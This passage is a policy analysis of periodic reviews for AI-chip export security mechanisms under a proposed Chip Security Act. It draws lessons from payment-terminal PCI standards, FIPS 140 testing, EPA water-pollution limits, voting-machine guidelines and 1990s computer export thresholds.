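The card industry has dealt with installed hardware for much longer. Shops keep payment terminals, which handle PINs, for years while attacks improve. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the big card companies set up, publishes security requirements for such devices, called PIN Transaction Security (PTS). A manufacturer sends a new model to a recognised laboratory for testing, and the Council approves it under the version of the requirements that the laboratory used.

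In its *PCI PIN Transaction Security Device Testing and Approval Program Guide* (2020), the PCI Security Standards Council said it would normally update the requirements every three years. The guide's list of changes shows revisions for version 4 in September 2013 and for version 5 in 2016. Version 6 was out by June 2020, and version 7 followed in June 2025. The gaps between versions have grown from about three years to four and then five.

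Manufacturers can get new models approved under a version until its closing date, 12 months after the Council publishes the next version. This gives them time to adjust their designs. Approvals already given last for years after the closing date and then all expire together. The terminal maker Ingenico (2026) says an approval lasts about 10 to 12 years.

Expiry mainly stops new sales and installations. Verifone (2024), another terminal maker, told customers that models with expired version 5 approvals could not be newly deployed except to repair or replace similar ones. The payment company Adyen said in *What are the key timelines and milestones?* that it would stop selling version 5 terminals at expiry, but that existing ones would remain in operation.

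According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *What are the expiry dates for PTS POI device approvals?*, the Council leaves individual card brands to decide how long shops may keep using expired terminals. National bodies may also set removal dates. According to Payments NZ's *EFTPOS upgrade deadline*, New Zealand's date for version 4 terminals is 2026, three years after the version's original expiry, while Australia's is 2033. Payments NZ attributes the difference to Australia's market, where banks issue most terminals and manage replacements directly with the manufacturers.

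Version 6 limited firmware approvals to three years, separately from hardware approvals, according to Digital Guardian's *PCI SSC Releases New Standard to Secure Devices*. A manufacturer must therefore keep renewing approval for the firmware on a terminal whose hardware may remain approved for a decade. Separate approval periods for firmware and hardware would also suit AI chips well.

### Why the expiry dates keep moving

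Every version since the third has had its expiry date postponed.

| Version | Original or earlier expiry | Later expiry | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 April 2020 | 30 April 2021 | Supply problems during the COVID-19 pandemic |
| 4 | 30 April 2023 | 30 April 2024 | Global supply-chain disruption |
| 5 | 30 April 2026 | 30 April 2027 | Too few technicians, scarce hardware and complex upgrades |
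| 6 | April 2030 | April 2031, then April 2032 | Extended along with the closing date while version 7 was late |

The version 3 dates come from the supplier NCR Voyix (2025), and the reason comes from VikingCloud's *PTS POI v3 Device Expiration*. The Council announced the other dates in *Expiry Date Extended for PCI PTS POI v4 Devices* (2022), *Extension of Expiration of PCI PTS POI v5 Devices* (2025) and two bulletins on version 6.

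The version 6 extensions had less to do with shops than with the late arrival of version 7, since nobody had yet had trouble replacing version 6 terminals. Version 6 was due to close to new models on 30 June 2024. In April of that year, the Council postponed both that date and the expiry date by a year, saying in *Extension of Expiration of the PCI PTS POI v6 Security Requirements* (2024) that work on version 7 would "commence soon". When it published version 7 in June 2025, it postponed both dates by another year in a second bulletin with the same title (2025), giving version 6 terminals two extra years in total.

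The Council acknowledged that version 4 and 5 devices may be less resistant to some newer attacks, but judged that a year's extension would not materially increase the risk. The bulletins give no figures for this. The judgement may be right, since one more year adds little to an approval that has already lasted a decade. But three one-year postponements, each for a different generation, suggest that an expiry date set several years ahead is partly a negotiating position. Buyers who have learned this will be slower to replace their hardware next time.

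The card industry has more power over an owner who refuses to upgrade than the Commerce Department would have. A payment terminal is useless unless a payment company processes its transactions. Many providers add a warning or fee to the bills of shops with outdated hardware, according to Mollie's *PCI compliance for payment terminals*, and a card brand could refuse the terminal entirely. A GPU, however, can train a model without anyone else's permission. Expiry would therefore work on cloud companies that need new licences and customers, but would have hardly any effect on chips that smugglers have already moved to China.

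### Exempting installed chips or including them

The first argument for exempting installed chips is that their owners relied on the rules in force when they bought them. A cloud company that borrowed money to buy lawful chips planned to use them for years, and a requirement that arrives in the third year may upset that plan. The loss depends on the requirement. The firmware update above costs about $2 per GPU in lost time. If a new rule made the owner scrap a $45,000 GPU with three of its five years left, the loss would be about $27,000, or $270 million for 10,000 GPUs. Cost is therefore a very good reason to exempt installed chips from requirements for new circuits, but it hardly justifies exempting them from updates.

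The effect on foreign buyers' trust is harder to estimate. A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that new mandates could drive foreign customers away from American chips. He voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. The analogy is imperfect because a location check is much less burdensome than munitions rules. He also cites Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026. Those shipments were in China, where Washington already restricts American sales, so they show little about what a Malaysian buyer would do.

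His argument is stronger against duties imposed after the sale than against the bill in general. A buyer can consider a known requirement before ordering, but not one that Commerce adds three years later. A foreign government may also reasonably dislike Washington being able to keep changing the terms for machines in its country.

However, an exemption rewards anyone who buys before the change. If buyers bring forward half of the next year's purchases and exports are the same each year, 90% of chips would be under the old rule a year after the change, instead of 80%. If exports double each year, the share would be 74% instead of 48%. In the payment terminal market, Verifone openly told its customers that buying version 5 models before the expiry date was acceptable.

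Most honest buyers would have little reason to stockpile AI chips before a new requirement takes effect. Borrowing $45,000 at 8% interest to buy a chip six months early would cost $1,800, far more than the $20 the mechanism would add to the price. But a smuggler who expects to earn an extra $10,000 per diverted chip would pay the $1,800 if the new mechanism would stop the diversion. Limited supply and licence quotas would reduce early buying, but the people the requirement was meant to catch would make up a disproportionate share of the early buyers.

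Under the amendment, Commerce could also give them up to two years' warning of a required enhancement by naming it in its unclassified report to Congress. For a firmware change, Commerce could shorten the warning to a few months.

New requirements should therefore cover only what owners can change on their installed chips, because a full exemption would be too generous and a duty to replace working hardware too harsh. After a grace period of perhaps six months, owners should have to install new firmware and follow new audit rules, but they should be allowed to keep the existing circuits until they retire the chips. Where a flaw in those circuits makes a location check unreliable, Commerce can inspect the affected sites more often. It can also reward cooperation, because the amendment requires it to develop incentives for adopting enhancements. For instance, a company that updated its whole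 fleet could get a faster decision on its next licence.

It is simplest to get the owner's agreement before the chip is exported. Commerce could require every buyer, as a condition of export, to install later security updates and admit inspectors under the audit rules in force at the time of inspection. Buyers would know the terms when they paid, which answers much of the reliance objection, and they could no longer avoid new audits or firmware by buying early. Commerce would need to include the condition in its first rule, because each year of exports without it would add more chips whose owners Commerce could only ask to comply.

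## The work a yearly review creates

The annual review would take staff time at the Commerce Department, as would inspecting foreign data centres, checking firmware versions and keeping a register of chips. The review would decide whether to change those duties. Huizenga's amendment assigns it to the Secretary of Commerce, who would almost certainly hand it to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The amendment sets out what each assessment must contain, but it authorises no money for the work, names no laboratory and doesn't specify how the work would be divided.

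### One review, task by task

A sensible division would look like this.

| Task | Who would do it | Laboratory needed? | Confidential vendor data needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect candidates and new attacks | BIS engineers | No | Only for unpublished work |
| Test the candidates | Government or commercial laboratories | Yes, for circuits and seals | Usually |
| Consult other departments and the public | BIS policy staff | No | Some, shared within government |
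| Estimate the cost of circumvention | The same laboratories, with BIS investigators | Yes, for physical attacks | Usually |
| Write the report to Congress | BIS policy staff and lawyers | No | In a classified annex, if at all |
| Make a rule, if one is needed | BIS lawyers and engineers | No | Little |

Collecting material for the review would take only two or three engineers, who could read the past year's conference papers, patents and vendors' security bulletins and ask companies what they are working on. They should also collect new attacks on the mechanisms already in force, since the purpose of the review is to improve those mechanisms.

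Testing costs more, by an amount that depends on the candidate. To test a location check, BIS needs ordinary servers in several countries and some chips whose owners agree to take part. To test a circuit that guards a key, it needs lasers, microscopes and specialists in attacking chips, and few laboratories have all of these. The required consultation with the Department of Energy is useful here because the department runs the national laboratories, one of which, Sandia, makes specialised chips for nuclear weapons. State and Defense would mostly contribute judgements, such as which governments will admit inspectors and how badly a foreign army wants the chips. BIS has to consult all three departments but does not need their agreement.

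A laboratory can attack a chip without the designer's help, as academic researchers do. This shows what an outsider could do, but the laboratory may spend months working out the layout and still miss a weakness that any former employee would know. If the designer provides circuit diagrams and source code, the laboratory works faster and gets a better idea of what a well-funded smuggler could do.

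Commerce may have trouble getting that material. It can demand information only for its register of exported chips, and a company could argue that the register does not require circuit diagrams. BIS would probably do better not to accept a mechanism until its designer has let a laboratory examine it.

Estimating the cost of circumvention also takes laboratory time, because someone has to repeat a successful attack on several chips to find the cost per chip. The estimate also needs a figure for what a smuggler can earn, which investigators who have followed smuggling cases would supply.

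If the report is due in December, BIS would need perhaps two months to write it and clear it with other departments, and another month before that to finish the circumvention estimate. If testing takes six months, collecting has to end by about March. Some attacks that became public in the summer would have to wait for the next review, unless BIS kept laboratory time free for them.

The assessment creates smaller tasks, such as developing the incentives for enhancements. Outside the review, Commerce must write the yearly comparison with foreign chips and "routinely modify" the definition of the products the law covers.

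The jobs also overlap. In 2030, BIS could be finishing a rule based on the 2028 review, drafting another based on the 2029 review, and carrying out the 2030 review, probably with the same few engineers.

### What the budget office priced

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, assessed the House committee's version of the bill in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), dated 1 May. CBO expected the bill to create work for ten full-time employees at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million over fiscal years 2026 to 2031. They would finalise the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare the reports to Congress. CBO based the figure on information from BIS about similar controls.

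The estimate has no separate line for reviewing mechanisms and does not mention laboratory tests. Yearly spending is also nearly flat, at about $2 million from 2027 to 2030 and $3 million in 2031, which fits routine administration better than a workload that grows as reviews and rules overlap.

CBO probably priced only one assessment, whereas Congress is now considering four. FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, published its *Action Alert* (2026) the day before the committee vote. It lists "an assessment" of possible enhancements, but in the next line describes the comparison with foreign chips as annual. The passages that Rehman quotes from the committee text also refer to one assessment, due two years after enactment. Neither source is conclusive, because a summary can omit details and Huizenga's June amendment also says "the assessment" although it plainly requires more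 than one.

Even if the March text did repeat the assessment, the $12 million would not cover every review on the present timetable. If the President signs the bill in December 2026, the last review is due in December 2031. That is in fiscal 2032, which starts on 1 October 2031, and CBO did not estimate staff spending beyond fiscal 2031.

The budget below is a rough estimate for one annual review. The staff cost is CBO's average and the chip price comes from the Malaysian trade records, but the quantities and the laboratory fee are guesses.

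| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Five BIS staff at $240,000 | $1.2 million |
| Three laboratory evaluations at $400,000 | $1.2 million |
| Twenty ruined chips at $45,000 | $0.9 million |
| **Total** | **$3.3 million** |

Four such reviews would cost $13.2 million, slightly more than CBO's estimate for everything the bill asks of BIS. That is very little compared with the trade the review is meant to protect. One review would cost about 0.4% of the $787 million that a single Malaysian customer paid for Nvidia processors. The country can very likely afford the reviews, but BIS may not get the money, because CBO's figures depend on Congress appropriating it and a defence authorisation act does not appropriate money.

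### Staff, licences and computer systems at BIS

BIS is a small agency for its workload. It received about $191 million for fiscal 2025 and had fewer than 600 staff, so ten more people would increase its staff by about 2%. It was already struggling with its main job, deciding on export licences. In August 2025, Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck and that an official had described the backlog as the longest in more than three decades. The November 2026 rule, which requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, will add applications from some of the busiest markets.

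The engineers who can judge a chip security mechanism are largely the same people who can judge a difficult chip licence. If Congress sets a deadline for the report while thousands of exporters are waiting for answers, BIS staff will have to neglect either the report or the licences. Eastland reported that negotiators on the defence package had also cleared the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales to China, and the Match Act, on chipmaking equipment. Both would add to BIS's work, and the ten employees in CBO's estimate are for the Chip Security Act alone.

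FDD Action, which wants the bill passed, argues that BIS cannot keep up with diversion on the present scale without technology that helps companies report it. The point is reasonable, since a timed reply costs much less than a flight to Kuala Lumpur. But alarms also create work. In the earlier example, a check on 100,000 chips with a 1% false alarm rate produced 1,089 alarms. If each took two working days to resolve, the total would be 2,178 days, or a year's work for about ten people, which is the whole staff in CBO's estimate. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce that to a year's work for less than two people. The real numbers should be lower, because alarms from one building can often be checked together, but an improvement found in a review could still easily save more staff time than the review took.

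Two other bills that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 22 April 2026 would address BIS's capacity more directly. One would let it hire up to 25 technical experts from outside the ordinary civil service and pay them about as much as senior federal employees. CBO's *BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails for Technological Handling Act* (2026) puts the average cost at about $390,000 per expert a year, including benefits and operating expenses. The other bill would modernise the agency's computer systems to improve cybersecurity and make it easier to share data with outsiders (CBO, *H.R. 4920, Bureau of Industry and Security Information Technology Modernization Act*, 2026).

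| Bill | What it would pay for | CBO estimate, 2026–2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, March 2026 text | Ten staff | $12 million |
| Hiring bill | Up to 25 technical experts | $45 million |
| Computer systems bill | New information technology | $99 million |

The hiring bill would probably help the review most. An expert at $390,000 costs over 60% more than the average employee in the chip estimate, which gives some idea of what BIS must offer to compete with chip companies. Five such experts would cost nearly $2 million a year. But the bill is meant for licensing and enforcement in general, so other work would compete with the review for the experts' time. The hiring authority would expire after five years. If the bill became law at the same time as the Chip Security Act, the authority would end in the month the last review was due.

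Better computers would matter most for the register and the failure reports, which could run to hundreds of thousands of entries. CBO expected the computer bill to lead to almost no spending in its first year and about $21 million in its second, out of a total of $99 million. If spending followed that pattern from fiscal 2027, BIS would have spent about a fifth of the money by the time the first review was due, and would probably still be relying on its old systems.

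### A testing queue: the FIPS 140 programme

The Commerce Department already runs a programme that tests security hardware, and the programme has struggled to keep up. It validates cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that holds keys and encrypts data, against the requirements of Federal Information Processing Standard 140 (FIPS 140). Federal agencies must use validated modules when they encrypt sensitive information. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of Commerce, runs the programme with Canada's cybersecurity agency.

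A vendor hires an accredited private laboratory, which tests the module and sends NIST a report. The report waits until a reviewer is free. The reviewer usually has questions, which the laboratory answers, sometimes after more tests. NIST then issues a certificate.

The standard itself has changed slowly.

| Version | Approved | Time since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-1 | January 1994 | – |
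| FIPS 140-2 | May 2001 | 7 years 4 months |
| FIPS 140-3 | March 2019 | 17 years 10 months |

The change to the third version took seven and a half years, from the approval of the new text to the end of the old certificates. Laboratories could not submit modules for testing under the new version until September 2020, and NIST accepted new modules under the old one until April 2022. It set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list. Agencies should not buy modules on that list for new systems, but they may keep using them in existing systems if they accept the risk.

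In 2023 and 2024, laboratories commonly waited more than a year for NIST to review their reports. NIST has been automating parts of the process, which should shorten the wait, but the end of FIPS 140-2 gave vendors a strong reason to submit new modules at about the same time. NIST's public list of modules in process changes so often that any count soon becomes outdated.

The wait in such a queue is roughly the number of reports in it divided by the number that reviewers finish each month. Suppose laboratories send in 25 reports a month and reviewers finish 20. The queue grows by five a month, so after two years 120 reports are waiting and a new one takes six months to reach a reviewer. Publishing a better standard at that point doesn't shorten the queue, and may lengthen it if the new tests are harder to check. Buyers then keep using old products under the old certificates, whatever the new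 standard requires.

A FIPS certificate applies to specific versions of a module, so a vendor that patches a flaw may have to submit the new version. Until NIST finishes reviewing it, customers can use either a validated module with a known flaw or a repaired module without a certificate. AI chips get new firmware often enough that Commerce could easily create the same problem with its reviews.

Commerce could avoid most of this work by limiting what needs a certificate. Suppose ten chip models are on sale, each with six firmware releases a year. Evaluating every release in a laboratory would mean 60 evaluations a year, which would take 20 teams if each can complete three. If Commerce instead certifies only the part of the chip that protects the key, and each design lasts two years, there would be five evaluations a year, which two teams could handle. Vendors could release firmware after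 running their own tests, and a laboratory could check a sample later.

The queue for AI chips would be shorter than the one for FIPS 140, because very few companies design advanced AI chips while many make cryptographic modules. But the specialists are scarce, and companies that want smart cards or encryption modules tested may need the same people.

### The burden on chip designers

CBO's figures leave out most of the cost of designing and installing a mechanism, so they are not evidence that the bill would cost industry little. CBO found that the bill's private-sector mandate would cost less than $214 million a year, the legal threshold for 2026, but that mandate covers only the duty of companies without licences to give Commerce information on request. CBO left out any requirement attached to an export licence, because nobody has a right to a licence and the law therefore does not count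 its conditions as mandates.

The work should be modest for software and procedures. Circuits are harder to change because an advanced chip commonly takes two to four years to design, and engineers settle the circuits long before the chip goes on sale. Suppose a design takes three years, and the team can add a security circuit without delaying the chip only during the first year. For a chip due in December 2030, that first year ends in December 2028, just as the first review is due. The designer would have days to react to the report, although Huizenga's amendment would let Commerce require the circuit from the day the chip went on sale.

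A designer with several chip generations in progress at once would have to decide every year whether to add a circuit early in case Commerce required it later. If adding it early costs $5 million and adding it late costs $60 million in redesign and lost sales, the early circuit is worth adding whenever the chance of a requirement is above 5 ÷ 60, or about 8%. That chance is hard to estimate, and a wrong guess would leave the company with either a useless circuit it had paid for or a chip it could not export.

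The former congressman writing in Townhall argues that the Chip Security Act and the two related bills would bring "greater cost and uncertainty" for companies selling American technology. He adds that lost overseas sales would leave those companies with less money for research. He objects to the bills as a whole, but the chance of new requirements each year is the kind of uncertainty he describes.

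Supporters can reply that chip companies could plan for scheduled reviews more easily than for the unscheduled rule changes they face now. After BIS set performance limits in October 2022, Nvidia designed two chips, the A800 and the H800, to stay within them for the Chinese market. BIS changed the limits a year later and restricted both chips. A broader rule of January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have extended restrictions to countries around the world, but the Trump administration stopped enforcing it and moved to rescind it, as Townhall's columnist notes with approval. Chip designers had no review calendar that would have led them to expect either change. Under the amendment, companies would know when each report was due, could submit evidence beforehand and might get up to two years' notice of a new requirement.

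I find the reply convincing for mechanisms, but it has limits. Designers would know when Commerce must conduct a review, but not what it will decide. Commerce could also still issue sudden rules, because the amendment preserves its other export control powers. A promise about timing would help designers most. For example, in the roadmap it sends to Congress with each report, Commerce could promise to require new circuits only in designs begun after the report that names them. Better circuits would then take longer to arrive, but that delay is easier to accept if firmware and inspections can change in the meantime.

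The other burden is disclosing how the mechanisms work. A detailed description of how a chip guards its key would be valuable to a competitor and even more so to a smuggler. The amendment extends the existing confidentiality rule for information given to BIS, but that rule restricts officials and wouldn't stop hackers. If BIS collected such descriptions from every designer, a single theft could expose them all.

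BIS does not need to hold the designs. In the FIPS programme, private laboratories hired by the vendor examine the sensitive material and send their reports to NIST. BIS could do the same, or send its own specialists to read the documents at the designer's offices. Having the vendor pay the laboratory saves public money but gives the laboratory a reason to please the vendor. For a mechanism meant to resist the chip's owner, Commerce should choose the laboratory itself, even if the designer pays.

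### Full reviews or a light screening first

Much of this work comes from evaluating every candidate in full. BIS could instead review each one briefly every year and reserve laboratory tests and circumvention estimates for those that look promising.

Suppose there are twelve candidates a year, a full assessment takes six staff-months, and a screening takes half a staff-month. Assessing all twelve takes 72 staff-months, or six people for a year. Screening all twelve first takes six staff-months. If three go on to a full assessment, those take another 18, for a total of 24 staff-months, or two people for a year. The number of laboratory evaluations also falls from twelve to three.

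Screening saves work whenever *s* is less than (1 − *p*) × *f*, where *s* is the time to screen a candidate, *f* is the time for a full assessment, and *p* is the share of candidates that go on to a full assessment. In the example, screening would save work even if it took four months per candidate. It stops being worthwhile only if nearly every candidate passes.

An early House draft had both levels of review but connected them badly. Huizenga (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, proposed one full assessment within two years of enactment, much like the one in his later amendment. He also kept the Senate bill's yearly review of new mechanisms, a light screening that led only to a report. If Commerce had found a promising mechanism in 2030, the draft would have provided no second full assessment to test it. The draft also looked unfinished, since it made the report on the full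 assessment due a year before the assessment itself.

The June 2026 amendment requires the full assessment every year, but it gives Commerce considerable freedom over how many methods to examine. The only methods it names are ways of preventing tampering, and it leaves the rest to the Secretary. BIS could use a quick screening to decide which methods need the full analysis, and could update the previous year's analysis where little has changed.

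Quick screening will sometimes reject a good candidate. If BIS wrongly rejects one good candidate in five and screens the rejected ones afresh the following year, it will reject only one good candidate in 25 twice, assuming the second judgement is independent of the first. The second judgement may not be independent, because people tend to confirm their earlier decisions. BIS could have a different engineer do the second screening, and publish its reasons for each rejection so that the developer can answer them.

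The more serious danger is that reviewers will treat the mechanisms already in force as settled and spend their time on new ones. A mechanism can weaken gradually as equipment gets cheaper, without any single announcement that reviewers would notice in a screening. BIS should therefore fully test each existing mechanism in a laboratory at least once during the four reviews. With four mechanisms in use, that means testing one a year, in addition to promising new mechanisms.

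Wrongly rejecting a candidate does more harm in the last review, due in December 2031, because BIS does not have to reconsider the candidate afterward. BIS should therefore send doubtful candidates for full testing in that review, even if it would have left them for another year in 2029, and should book the laboratories early enough.

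## Whether reviews required by law keep technical rules current

The case for an annual review is that a rule which officials examine every year will stay up to date. That follows only if four things happen each time:

1. The reviewer notices new techniques and new attacks.
2. The reviewer judges them correctly.
3. The reviewer has the power to change the rule.
4. The reviewer uses that power.

If each of the four steps has a 90% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, a review that ought to change the rule will do so about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If the first three steps keep that success rate but the agency makes only a third of the changes it knows it should make, the figure drops to about 24%.

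Every failure adds another interval to the lag. Let *q* be the chance that a review deals with an attack that it should deal with. As before, *T* is the interval between reviews and *P* is the time from a review to the date when exporters must comply. Then:

average lag = *T* ÷ 2 + *T* × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q* + *P*

The middle term is the extra wait when one or more reviews don't lead to action. With yearly reviews, a two-year *P* and a *q* of 25%, the average lag is 5.5 years, compared with 2.5 years if every review leads to action. Half-yearly reviews would cut the 5.5-year lag to 3.75 years. Keeping yearly reviews but raising *q* to 50% would cut it to 3.5 years.

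The formula assumes that reviews continue indefinitely and that the outcome of each is independent of the others. The chip bill requires only four reviews. If each has a 25% chance of dealing with an attack published before the first review, there is a 32% chance that none of them will. That chance would be higher if the agency declined to act for the same reason every year.

Nobody can measure *q* for chip security mechanisms yet, but American agencies have reviewed other technical rules for long enough to show where reviews fail.

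### Water pollution limits

The Clean Water Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit what factories discharge, industry by industry, according to what available treatment technology can achieve. Because treatment improves, the Act also requires an annual review of EPA's guidelines for factories that discharge into rivers and lakes, and a review of the limits themselves at least every five years. EPA must revise them "if appropriate" and publish a plan for this work every two years.

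EPA has set limits for 59 industries. In January 2023 it declined to revise the limits for seven of them, including petroleum refining, fertilisers and pesticides, and environmental groups sued. The groups pointed out that none of these limits had changed for 30 years or more, according to the appeal court's ruling, *Waterkeeper Alliance v. USEPA* (Ninth Circuit, 2025). Clean Water Action, one of the groups, says that some are over 40 years old. Limits that old have been due for at least 30 annual reviews. These seven are 12% of the 59 industries, but the share with old limits could be much higher, because the groups did not have to challenge every old limit.

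EPA reviews the limits in stages. It ranks all 59 industries by the pollution they discharge, gives the highest-ranked ones a preliminary review, and then picks one or a few for a detailed study, which can take years. It decides whether to write a new rule only after that study. This process resembles the screening suggested above for chip security mechanisms, and it went wrong at the first stage, the ranking.

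The ranking did not factor in whether treatment technology had improved, so EPA could not use it to identify outdated limits. Its data mostly covered pollutants that EPA already regulated, because factories generally report only the pollutants that their permits limit. For example, only 9 of 331 facilities in the petroleum refining category reported their total nitrogen. The ranking also excluded factories that discharge into public sewers, which make up about three quarters of the facilities that the limits cover.

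Commerce could easily make the same mistake if it ranks mechanisms by the failures they report. A location check that smugglers defeat with copied keys would rank highly, because it would not report a copied key as a failure.

EPA also judged poorly in some cases where it had the evidence. In a preliminary review of plastics moulding, it found that average discharges of several pollutants were about a tenth of what the limits allowed, a strong sign that the limits were too loose. It also found that 98% of the industry's pollution came from stormwater, which the limits do not cover. EPA still concluded, without explaining why, that revising the limits was unlikely to achieve much compared with work on other industries. Fertiliser plants had ranked very high for nutrient pollution in an earlier cycle, and EPA had marked them for further study. In the next cycle, EPA ranked industries by a wider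 range of pollutants, and fertiliser dropped off the list.

The courts have distinguished the duty to review from the duty to revise. In *Our Children's Earth v. EPA*, the Ninth Circuit (2008) held that EPA could decide whether to revise its guidelines and whether to use technology-based criteria when reviewing them. The 2025 ruling narrowed that freedom. EPA must review every limit. It does not have to revise a limit just because it is out of date, and it may cite a lack of resources, but it must give a reasoned explanation for leaving each limit unchanged that takes some account of changes in technology. EPA had not given one, so the court sent the decision back for it to reconsider or explain properly, but did not order it to write any new limits.

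One of the three judges, Carlos Bea, dissented. He thought the groups were really challenging EPA's screening method and had brought their case in the wrong court.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had criticised the same gaps in EPA's method in 2012, 11 years before EPA used a similar one in the 2023 plan. The audit did not make EPA fix the problem, but the lawsuit at least made it reopen the decision.

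EPA has since moved to improve its data. In *Preliminary Effluent Guidelines Program Plan 16* (2024), which reports on its 2022 and 2023 annual reviews together, EPA said it would seek standing approval to collect information from many industries on their waste, treatment and finances. EPA also planned to propose updated limits for some chemical manufacturers in January 2026, but the law firm Kelley Drye noted in its commentary *Updates to PFAS Effluent Limitation Guidelines Under the Clean Water Act* that the agency had not yet sent the proposal to the White House budget office, which reviews major rules.

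A revision can also be short-lived. EPA tightened its limits for steam power plants in 2024, then extended the deadlines for meeting them (EPA, 2025). In May 2026, it proposed to revise the limits for one type of polluted water from coal ash, a change estimated to save $446 million to $1.09 billion a year (EPA, 2026). A legal duty to keep reviewing a rule also gives a new administration regular chances to weaken it.

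Chip rules differ from water rules in two ways. An outdated chip rule is worse, because an old water limit still keeps some pollution out of rivers, whereas a mechanism that smugglers have learned to defeat may do almost nothing. But Commerce would have perhaps four or five mechanisms to review instead of 59 industries, so it would find it harder to blame a lack of staff for failing to review one.

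### Voting-system guidelines

The Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a small federal agency that Congress created in 2002, publishes guidelines for the security, accuracy and accessibility of voting machines. The guidelines are voluntary under federal law. But they strongly influence what manufacturers build, because many states have adopted the federal programme in their own laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Standards and Guidelines for Voting Systems*.

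| Version | Adopted | Time since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | December 2005 | – |
| 1.1 | March 2015 | 9 years 3 months |
| 2.0 | February 2021 | 5 years 10 months |

The first version of the guidelines updated standards from 2002, according to the EAC's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines*. When the EAC adopted version 2.0, the campaign group Common Cause said in *After 15 Years, New Voting System Guidelines Bolster Election Security* that the work had taken more than 15 years of drafting, consultation and review.

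Some of the delay came from vacancies at the EAC rather than a failure to notice new technology. The EAC needs three commissioners' votes to adopt guidelines, and it had fewer than three commissioners from late 2010 until the Senate confirmed new ones in December 2014. In that period it could not adopt a revision its staff had already drafted. Annual reviews in those years would have failed at the third step, however good the analysis was.

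The EAC had no regular cycle for updating its voting system guidelines until April 2022, when its four commissioners unanimously adopted a lifecycle policy. EAC (2022) said the policy would make updates predictable and let the guidelines evolve with technology. The commissioners unanimously adopted a revised policy in April 2024, according to the EAC's *2024 Voluntary Voting System Guidelines Review* (2025). The revised *VVSG Lifecycle Policy* (2024) is intended to help manufacturers move to new versions and to establish "consistent periodic review, update, and versioning".

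At the end of each fiscal year, the head of the testing programme sends the EAC's executive director a report on changes that outsiders have suggested. The EAC's web page on the guidelines says this feedback "will inform the decision" about updates, so the commissioners can leave the guidelines unchanged every year, even if the reports are thorough.

As of October 2026, four and a half years after the first lifecycle policy, version 2.0 of the voting system guidelines was still the latest, according to *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) by ES&S, a maker of voting machines. The EAC was reviewing version 2.1 but had not approved it.

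Leaving the guidelines alone may have been the right decision, because manufacturers were still catching up with them. The first system certified to version 2.0 appears to have been Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard, in mid-2025, more than four years after the EAC adopted that version. When the lifecycle policy was still a draft, NASED, the association of state election directors, said that nearly every jurisdiction in the country relied on equipment certified to version 1.0. A new version every year would have kept changing the requirements for manufacturers while most voters continued to use the same machines. Updating the standard in the FIPS 140 programme did not by itself put newer equipment into use either.

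A deadline influenced manufacturers more than the yearly report did. Since November 2023, the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) has accepted entirely new voting systems for testing only against version 2.0 of its voting system guidelines. Existing machines kept their certificates, and manufacturers could still modify them, so no county had to discard working equipment.

Voting machines, like AI chips, face determined attackers and stay in use for years. But the local governments that own voting machines want them to be secure and will install a fix once they can afford it. The owner of a diverted chip wants its security mechanisms to fail, so Commerce cannot count on owners to fix flaws before the rule is updated.

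### Computer thresholds in export controls

Commerce has reviewed export rules for computing before. In the 1990s, exporters needed a licence to ship computers above a speed threshold, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to many countries. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so the government had to keep raising the threshold or require licences for machines that anyone could buy in a shop. A GAO official told the Senate in May 2000 that the President had revised the controls four times since 1993 (Johnson, 2000). In 1999 the Clinton administration had promised to review them every six months.

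The defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998 required the President to send Congress a report justifying changes to the threshold, and GAO checked the reports. The first one GAO examined, from July 1999, did not fully meet the law's requirements, according to its *Export Controls* (1999).

The next reports were little better. In January 2001 the outgoing administration relaxed the controls considerably. According to LinuxSecurity's *GAO knocks computer export controls*, Susan Westin of GAO testified that the administration had failed to address all the militarily significant uses of computers at the new levels. A year later the Bush administration raised the threshold for countries such as China, India and Russia from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the report supporting this increase focused on how widely available such computers were. IT World Canada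 reported that the administration expected powerful machines with 32 Intel processors to flood the market in early 2002, and that GAO did not think the increase was adequately justified. The increase went ahead anyway because GAO cannot block such decisions.

GAO's deeper objection was that the government was measuring the wrong thing. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because a threshold for single machines does not stop a buyer from linking several smaller ones. Three computers rated at 80,000 MTOPS each would all have been below the 85,000 threshold, but together they had a theoretical 240,000, which was above even the later limit. According to a later GAO report, the 2000 report also found MTOPS to be "an outdated and invalid means" of measuring performance.

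GAO recommended that a panel of experts look for better approaches, and it lists the recommendation as implemented. Commerce replaced MTOPS with a different measure in 2006, more than five years after GAO called the system ineffective. For years, frequent reviews had kept the MTOPS limit up to date even though the measure itself was obsolete. A chip review could fail in the same way if it kept tightening the time limit for a location check after smugglers had learned to copy the keys.

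The chip controls of October 2022 had a similar weakness. They restricted only chips that exceeded both a threshold for computing speed and a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second for the links between chips. Within about a month, Nvidia announced the A800, which computed as fast as the restricted A100 but escaped the rule because its links ran at only 400 gigabytes per second. The Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test in October 2023, roughly 11 months after the announcement.

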